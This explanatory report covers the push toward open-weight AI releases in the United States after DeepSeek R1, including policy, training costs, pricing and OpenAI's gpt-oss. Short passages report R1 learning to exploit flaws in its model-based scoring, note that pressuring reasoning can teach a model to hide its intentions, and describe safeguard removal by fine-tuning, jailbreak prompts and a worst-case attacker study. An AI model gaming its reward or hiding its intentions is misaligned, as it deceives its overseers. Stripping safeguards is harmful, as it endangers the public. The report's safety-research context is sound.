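# Competitive pressure toward open weights after DeepSeek R1

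## What open weights are and where American practice stood before January 2025

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the models.

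Whether to publish model weights became a matter of national policy in the United States after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model close to the best American systems. American companies with closed models had to decide whether to follow, and the government had to decide whether it wanted them to. One worry was a race to open, in which developers publish stronger weights, or publish sooner and test less, because their rivals have published. The alternative is that developers keep room for restraint, meaning they can still withhold, delay, weaken or filter a release for safety reasons while rivals publish. Telling the two apart requires knowing what publishing weights does and what American firms were doing before R1.

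### Degrees of openness

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training recipe, so a well-funded outsider could rebuild it. Most models that companies advertise as "open" fall between the two. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the label "open source" often overstates how transparent these releases are, since nobody can reproduce a model without its data and code. They add that firms may have legitimate reasons to withhold those parts, such as protecting a competitive advantage.

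Meta presented its Llama 2 model as open source in 2023. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disagreed because Meta's licence restricted how people could use the model, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

The weights matter most for both competition and misuse because they are the part that is expensive to produce. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free.

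### What changes once weights are public

A developer cannot take back published weights. It can ask a download site to remove the files, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used that case in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) to explain why a release is practically irreversible.

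Open weights also let users remove safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, but someone with the weights can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing. This takes far less money and skill than building a model. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Users of closed models also find prompts that get around the refusals, but the developer can fix the flaw or ban the user.

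To do either, the developer has to see what users are doing, and with open weights it generally can't, because people run the model on their own machines or on ones rented from a cloud company. This privacy is the main attraction for a hospital that must not send patient records to a third party. But a licence forbidding certain uses has little force when the developer can't see how the model is used. Özcan and colleagues give the example of allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

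Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model and, if the licence allows, charge for its use. The developer then competes with sellers of its own model who did not pay to train it.

### Why firms publish and why they withhold

One commercial reason companies still publish weights is to encourage adoption. Programmers build tools around a model they can download freely, and a firm whose model becomes the common starting point benefits from their work. Publication also helps with recruiting, because many researchers want outsiders to see and use what they make.

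A firm's other reasons for releasing weights depend on how it earns money. A company that sells advertising, cloud computing or chips gains when models get cheaper, because cheaper models increase demand for what it sells. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue because selling AI is not its business. Entrepreneur reported that his frustration with Apple's control over its platform was a major motive. Releasing weights can also hurt a rival, which cannot charge much for a model if a free one is nearly as good. Firms that are behind benefit most from this tactic, and they also have the least revenue to lose.

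A firm that makes its money by selling access to its models has the opposite incentives. Publishing its best weights would let other hosts offer the same models for less and let competitors build on them. Many Chinese laboratories, for example, first built on Meta's Llama before they had strong models of their own, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of open models generally do not receive the user feedback and interaction logs that help closed developers improve their products.

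Safety is another reason to withhold weights, but it is hard to distinguish from commercial motives. A company that sells access to its strongest model would keep the weights private even if it thought publishing them was perfectly safe, so a closed model is weak evidence of restraint. Better evidence would be a company delaying or weakening a release that it had a commercial reason to make.

### American practice from GPT-2 to Llama 3

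The first well-known case of this kind came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) trained on the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and it called the decision to withhold it an experiment. OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters in May, shared the larger versions with selected partners for study, and released the full model in November.

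OpenAI was already taking other developers into account in these decisions. In February it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, but argued that withholding the model would at least limit who did so at first and give others time to discuss the consequences. In May it listed "the likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others" among its reasons for releasing the mid-sized version. By the last stage, substitutes (other routes to a comparable capability) had arrived, as outsiders had published larger language models than GPT-2, but OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its original plan. The stakes were low by later standards, because GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page and OpenAI had no product built on it to protect.

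OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, but in 2020 it offered GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, only through an API. With GPT-4 in 2023 it declined to disclose even the model's size, citing competition as well as safety. It still published narrower models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, but it did not release the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

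Meta moved the other way, at first partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Kapoor and colleagues treat the episode as proof that limits on who may hold weights are difficult to enforce. Meta released Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The Llama 3 models of April and July 2024 had mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy, according to Fortune (2024), and the largest matched or beat those rivals on several benchmarks. At the end of 2024 Meta was the one large American company that released the weights of its best models, a practice it later interrupted with the closed model Muse Spark.

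Google published the weights of its small Gemma models but kept the much larger Gemini family closed. The first Gemma models, released in February 2024, had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and drew on the research behind Gemini. Anthropic published no weights for its Claude models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published fully open models called OLMo, which were well short of the frontier (the most capable models at a given date). NTIA wrote that the companies that did publish weights released models, "though not always their most advanced models".

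Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task.

### Marginal risk

Whether such a lag makes publication safe depends on what one compares a release with. The American debate came to center on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A downloadable model that can recite facts about a dangerous pathogen adds almost no risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers that included employees of Meta and of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gave this example and contrasted it with fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but the marginal risk was considerable because image models that users had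 fine-tuned to depict one particular person made the job easy for people with no skill, and no developer could switch the models off.

Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, estimates how much of it exists without open models, reviews existing defences, gathers evidence that open models make it worse, judges how easily new defences could absorb the difference, and states what remains uncertain. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those studies could not by themselves show that open models increased the risks, though this did not prove the risks small. They also found, in February 2024, that open models added little to automated searches for software flaws, but this finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers had.

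NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. The last comparison makes sense for a government considering a ban, since a ban cannot recall weights already released. But it can hide the risk that builds up over a series of releases. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk because the previous release raised the baseline, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. Kapoor and colleagues likewise said that their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks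 and does not solve coordination problems between developers.

### US policy at the end of 2024

President Biden requested NTIA's report in an executive order of October 2023. After reading 332 public comments, the agency considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024 it chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was not enough to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

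One argument against restriction was that if foreign developers could publish comparable models, the risks would persist whatever the United States did, and investment and talent might move abroad. The agency proposed to track how far open models lagged behind closed ones, because the best closed models show what open models will later be able to do. It acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model.

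The Biden administration's last major step did not restrict published weights either. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule mainly about advanced chips that also placed the first US export controls on model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and required companies to get a licence to send those weights abroad. The government would presume approval for a list of close allies and denial for everyone else. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights.

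*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains a second part of the exemption, which released from control any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. In effect, the threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and the training compute of the leading open-weight model. Had someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would have dropped out of the controls. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, since guarding a closed model achieves little when an equivalent is free to download. It also meant that each large release, by anyone in any country, would have loosened American controls automatically. A company could also have published its weights worldwide without a licence, even if it needed one to store them in a foreign data centre.

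None of this took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal repeal, which also removed the control on model weights, came on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

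### Three meanings of "race to open"

When R1 appeared, no American law prevented the publication of weights, and American firms differed widely in what they published. The claim that they began to race after that can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

In the loosest sense, a shift toward open weights means that developers publish more models. A raw count is a poor measure of this. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, but many of the models on such sites are variants that users have made from somebody else's weights. A useful count would include only models that American developers trained themselves, and would note which companies published for the first time. Even a steep rise in that count could consist of small models that pose no threat to anyone.

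A stronger claim is that developers publish models closer to their own best. The relevant measure is the gap, in test scores or in months, between what a firm gives away and the strongest model it sells on the same day. In 2024 that gap was zero for Meta and large for Google. Epoch AI measures something different, the lag between open and closed models worldwide, which could shrink because Chinese developers improved even if no American firm changed its practice.

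The most important meaning for safety is that developers accept thinner safety margins. Signs would include less time between the end of training and publication, fewer tests in which the developer fine-tunes its own model as an attacker would, or a relaxed threshold in its safety framework (its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before release). Such evidence is scarce because companies choose what to disclose. For instance, Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework, but Meta may have run the tests without publishing the results.

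All three meanings are also causal, at least implicitly. A firm that publishes after a rival may have planned to do so for a year. Evidence that the rival's release influenced the decision would include plans that changed after it, or statements from the time in which the decision-makers named it as a reason. OpenAI made a statement of this kind in its May 2019 note, though it cited the general prospect of replication and no particular competitor.

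## The release of DeepSeek R1 and the first American reactions, January to March 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, published the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering a question. In these steps it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. R1 showed users the full chain, while OpenAI hid most of the reasoning of o1, a similar model it had sold since the previous autumn.

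R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the parameters are in blocks called experts. As Epoch AI explains, each token passes through one expert that is always active and eight of 256 others. The model therefore needs little computation for its size, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be in memory. At one byte each, they need at least nine of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres.

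For people without such a machine, DeepSeek also published six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models, so part of the release was improved versions of weights that an American company had given away.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and resell it. Its previous model, V3, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Stanford HAI. In R1's release notice, DeepSeek (2025) also allowed customers to train their own models on R1's outputs, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to train competing models. DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", but it did not release the training data, so R1 was open-weight rather than fully open.

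### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had trained to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first applied this to an experimental version, R1-Zero, using problems whose answers a computer can check.

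For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final result with the known solution or, if the answer was code, ran it against a set of tests. Answers also earned credit for keeping the reasoning in a fixed format. The training algorithm then scored each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem:

A = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

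Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and that correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25, and A is about 1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, in small steps that keep the model close to its previous version. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate the score an answer should get. Comparing the answers with one another makes that second model unnecessary.

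If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method depends on a base model that is already good enough to succeed sometimes. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty was in building V3, and notes that DeepSeek had developed the main ingredients gradually during 2024.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became longer and it rechecked its work more often, although nobody had trained it on worked examples of how to do so. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

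To turn this into a product, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added some 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on all of it. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. No program can check those qualities, so DeepSeek used other models to score them. It used these scores only for the final 400 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

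DeepSeek trained the six small models without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning them on the same 800,000 examples. Epoch AI points out that this explains why a company like OpenAI might keep its models' reasoning secret, because a rival that collects enough of it can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner at little cost.

### Scores against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released to programmers in December 2024. DeepSeek could not easily use that model from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

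| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
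| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 were almost level in mathematics, but o1 answered many more factual questions correctly. Epoch AI counted 11 measures with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. It suspected that o1 was somewhat better overall, since companies tend to publish the comparisons that suit them. On January 24, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where people vote between anonymous answers, in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

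R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, a shorter lag than any in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for open models.

### What the training cost

The $5.576 million training cost that made R1 famous was for a different model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) from 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek noted that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the cluster of 2,048 chips.

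DeepSeek had not disclosed the cost of the reinforcement learning in January 2025. Guo and colleagues later put it at $294,000, of which $202,000 went on R1-Zero, $82,000 on R1 and $10,000 on producing the training examples. This excludes the base model and the preparatory experiments on a smaller one. Adding the cost of the base model's final training run brings the total to about $5.9 million.

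Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs, but Epoch AI checked the arithmetic and found this implausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3 × 10^24 operations. To do that in the reported time, DeepSeek's chips needed to run at only 23% of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI guessed that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, more than the figure DeepSeek later gave.

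In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) compares DeepSeek's reported training costs with outside estimates of $79 million in computing costs for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Taboga cautions that most of the DeepSeek figures come from the company itself and that later analyses questioned them. Epoch AI's check supports the figures as the cost of one successful training run. A newcomer would have to spend much more, because it would first have to work out how to set up that run.

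DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' spending. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they deny deliberately adding such material in the final phase of training. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models.

### How published weights put pressure on closed developers

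DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much, and VentureBeat listed the same prices for o1. Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from profit margins, with DeepSeek selling close to cost and OpenAI far above it.

A closed rival could have cut its prices just as far, but because R1's weights were open, the model's low price no longer depended on DeepSeek. Another company could rent chips and offer R1 if DeepSeek raised its prices or if American customers did not want to send data to China. A host that charged much more than the cost of computing would lose customers to one that charged less. Taboga concludes that the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for R1.

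Later prices only partly fit this account. In April 2026, the median price among R1's hosts was $1.35 for input and $4.00 for output, according to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)*. Competition had not pushed the typical price below DeepSeek's launch price, which suggests that the launch price was already close to the lowest sustainable price. Even so, the typical host charged a fifteenth of o1's launch price for output.

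A cheap substitute hurts a closed developer only if customers switch to it. Taboga estimated usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to many models. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the traffic in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later, while their total usage grew more than thirteenfold. Switching is easier on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else, so a large shift to open models should have appeared there early. There was no such shift in the first year, although the closed models' share fell sharply in 2026. Taboga attributes the first year's stability to customers also paying for reliability, support and tools that fit their existing systems.

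The competition for developers moved faster. Stanford HAI found that users chose R1 and V3 because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many tasks, even where better models existed. By February 2025, Hugging Face users were uploading more models derived from Chinese weights than from American ones. Much of that growth came from Alibaba's Qwen models, which were already popular before R1, so DeepSeek was not solely responsible for it. The shift directly weakened the position of companies like Meta, which published weights partly so that others would build on them.

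Stanford HAI also writes that the success of freely licensed models pressured other developers to publish theirs. Its clearest example is Baidu, which released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models.

### Reactions in Washington

On January 27, investors sold American technology shares heavily, wiping out $1 trillion in value according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). President Trump brought up DeepSeek that day in his *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). He said that the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", as The Hill reported, and that cheaper AI could be positive because companies would spend less to get the same result. He did not say whether American companies should publish their weights.

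Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment, and exporting AI technology to China. It would also have barred Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies or investing in Chinese AI. His office tied the bill to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, calling DeepSeek's product "data-harvesting" and low-cost.

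Senator Hawley's bill defines technology to include software and refers to the export-control law for penalties, though it does not mention downloads. On that basis, 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both. Companies could be fined up to $100 million, according to TechInformed. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill was an attack on scientific exchange with China.

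The bill was written in response to Chinese open weights, but its export ban, read literally, might also have stopped American companies from releasing their own. Anyone in China can download weights from a public site, and the bill's trade provisions contain no exception for published material. The bill had little support. The law firm Covington noted that it had no cosponsors and no companion bill in the House.

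Narrower measures got further. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on January 31, and New York followed in February. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off federal devices. They were concerned that its app sends users' data to servers in China. A copy of R1 running on an American company's own machines sends DeepSeek nothing, so an agency could ban the app without objecting to the weights.

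The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in April 2025. The committee accused DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to China, censoring answers, and using Nvidia chips that the United States had tried to keep from Chinese developers. It also said the company had probably trained on the outputs of American models, and it recommended tighter export controls.

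All these proposals treated DeepSeek as a Chinese supplier or competitor. None dealt mainly with the question NTIA had studied in 2024, whether people could misuse a model this capable once its weights were public. DeepSeek had published no detailed safety evaluation with R1. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues rated its safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. They warned that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable. They also warned that further fine-tuning could undo its protections. R1 did better when DeepSeek combined it with a separate risk control system, but someone who downloads only the weights does not get that system.

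### Reactions from American companies

Meta and some investors took R1 as support for what they already believed. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on January 29 that a global open-source standard would emerge and that it should be American for the sake of national advantage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that R1 showed open models overtaking closed ones and that DeepSeek had benefited from open research, including Meta's. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had invested in the French open-model developer Mistral, called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" and praised its open release as a gift to the world. Because none of these men had changed his mind, their statements show how supporters of open weights used R1 in their arguments but are poor evidence of a race.

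On January 31, OpenAI held a question session on Reddit to present o3-mini, a small reasoning model. A user asked whether the company would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied that OpenAI was discussing this. He said he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was "not our current highest priority". Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, commented that OpenAI was considering more open releases but had made no final decision. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025) gives the full exchange and Weil's comment.

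People have often quoted the remark as a concession to DeepSeek. Altman wrote it eleven days after R1's release, which supports this reading, and Sherrer judged DeepSeek's success to be the likely motive. But neither the question nor Altman's answer mentioned DeepSeek. When another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models, he called R1 a very good model and said that OpenAI would produce better ones but "maintain less of a lead" than before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI could keep this promise to compete on quality without publishing its models' weights.

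Altman did credit R1 directly with one change, OpenAI's decision to disclose more of its models' reasoning. Asked whether users would be able to see that reasoning, he said that OpenAI would soon show a much more helpful and detailed version, and added "credit to r1 for updating us". The disclosure put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, since rivals can train on reasoning that they can read, but a much smaller one than publishing weights would have, and OpenAI could later stop showing the reasoning.

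By March, Altman was publicly promising an open-weight model, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

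## OpenAI's return to open weights with gpt-oss

On March 31, 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model within months. Two months earlier, he had told Reddit users that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. He wrote in the X post that OpenAI had considered such a release for a long time while other work took precedence, and that it now felt important, but he did not say what had changed. OpenAI posted a form asking developers what they wanted from the model and planned meetings with them in San Francisco, Europe and Asia.

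OpenAI first aimed to release its open weights in early summer. On June 10 Altman moved the release to later in the summer, saying the researchers had achieved something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On July 11, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again and gave no new date. He wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because nobody can pull weights back once they are out. The two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, came out on August 5. Two days later OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5, as a closed model.

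The July delay is some evidence of restraint, since OpenAI held back a release it had publicly promised and wanted to make. But the delay lasted only 25 days, and Altman announced it on the same day that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI also wanted time to see how its own model compared.

### What OpenAI published

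Like R1, both models divide most of their parameters among experts and use only a few experts for each token. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Both models handle only text.

The gpt-oss models' main practical advantage over R1 is that they need much less memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company stored the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, instead of the more common 8 or 16, and carried out the later stages of training in this format. The experts in the larger model hold 114.7 billion parameters, which take up about 61 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each. The remaining 2.1 billion parameters add about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The whole model therefore fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, while R1 needs at least nine. The smaller model runs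 on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

An outside evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), measured similar memory use. On the same kind of hardware, the smaller model produced 178 tokens a second and the larger one 128. The larger model used 2.6 times as much energy per completed answer.

OpenAI released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them, much like the MIT License that DeepSeek chose for R1. OpenAI also added a usage policy, which it can hardly enforce on private copies.

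Users can set the models to low, medium or high reasoning effort. At a higher setting, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, which takes more computation and usually gives better answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. The table shows results at high effort and without tools such as a web browser, except on SWE-bench, which requires the model to work on a code repository. The R1 scores are those DeepSeek reported in January 2025.

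| Test | Subject | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 92.1% | 95.8% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 60.7% | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 85.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 34.2% | 44.4% | 53.3% |
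| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 6.7% | 16.8% | 30.1% |

gpt-oss-20b has about a thirtieth of R1's parameters but equalled it in science and beat it in mathematics. Both OpenAI models knew far fewer facts. When they answered SimpleQA without a web browser, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer to 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b to 91%. OpenAI expected this, because smaller models have less room for knowledge about the world. The comparison also flatters gpt-oss somewhat. The two companies ran their own tests with different setups, and DeepSeek had released an improved R1 in May 2025.

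OpenAI mostly compared the models' general abilities with those of its own products, especially o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released in April. The launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), reports that gpt-oss-120b matches or exceeds o4-mini in competition programming, general problem solving and tool use, and beats it in mathematics and on health questions. The model card's claims are more cautious, generally describing gpt-oss-120b as approaching o4-mini. gpt-oss-120b scored lower than o4-mini on short factual questions (16.8% against 23.4%) and on a version of MMLU translated into 14 languages (81.3% against 85.2%).

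### What stayed secret

OpenAI described the training data only in outline, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It said it had trained the models to reason using techniques similar to those behind o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, but did not publish the training problems, the code or the details of the method. The models are therefore open-weight but not fully open. DeepSeek had also withheld its data but described its reinforcement learning in much more detail.

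The final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Goldman reported that Altman called the model "the result of billions of dollars of research". Both figures can be right, because the first, like DeepSeek's, covers only the final run. OpenAI released the model but did not share most of what it learned from the research.

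OpenAI had hidden its reasoning models' full chain of reasoning since o1, but users of gpt-oss can read it, which also means that competitors can train on it. OpenAI did not train the gpt-oss models to make their reasoning look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. It hoped that outside researchers would use the raw reasoning to develop ways of detecting misbehaviour. It also warned developers not to show this reasoning directly to their customers, since it can contain false or harmful statements.

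Companies that host the gpt-oss models have weaker control over them than OpenAI has over o4-mini. A host usually sets rules in a system message, a hidden instruction that should take priority over what the user writes. In one test where users gave instructions contradicting such a rule, gpt-oss-120b still followed the rule 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. The open models resisted known prompts for getting around refusals about as well as o4-mini, and OpenAI noted that a host can train them further to resist new ones.

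### Reasons for publishing

In the launch announcement, OpenAI gave mainly public-spirited reasons for the release. It said open models would speed up research and "lower barriers for emerging markets, resource-constrained sectors, and smaller organizations" that could not afford closed ones. Capable open weights "created in the US" would also help "expand democratic AI rails". Altman also described the release as part of building a "democratic" AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*. The announcement names no competitor, but the emphasis on American origin most likely refers to the Chinese models that programmers were then adopting.

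The same announcement shows several commercial reasons for the release. OpenAI's early partners, who included the French telecommunications company Orange and the research centre AI Sweden, tested uses such as running the models on their own premises to keep data secure. Organisations with that requirement could not easily have bought OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI also designed gpt-oss to work with the interface that programmers use for its paid models, which makes it easier to switch between them or combine them. It recommended the paid models to anyone who needed images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform.

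Releasing gpt-oss had a commercial cost, because other companies could now sell access to a model almost as good as o4-mini without paying OpenAI. The cost was low because OpenAI was about to replace o4-mini in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which arrived two days later. Meta, by contrast, had released the weights of its best models in 2024.

It is unclear how much of this was a response to R1. In the two months after R1 appeared, OpenAI went from treating an open-weights release as a low priority with no date to publicly committing to one. That timing fits the view that DeepSeek prompted the decision. But neither Altman's March post nor the launch announcement gives DeepSeek as a reason, and OpenAI also had customers asking for models they could run themselves.

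### The worst-case study

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the model that a skilled attacker could make from them. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model can do after someone retrains it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker OpenAI imagined, who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

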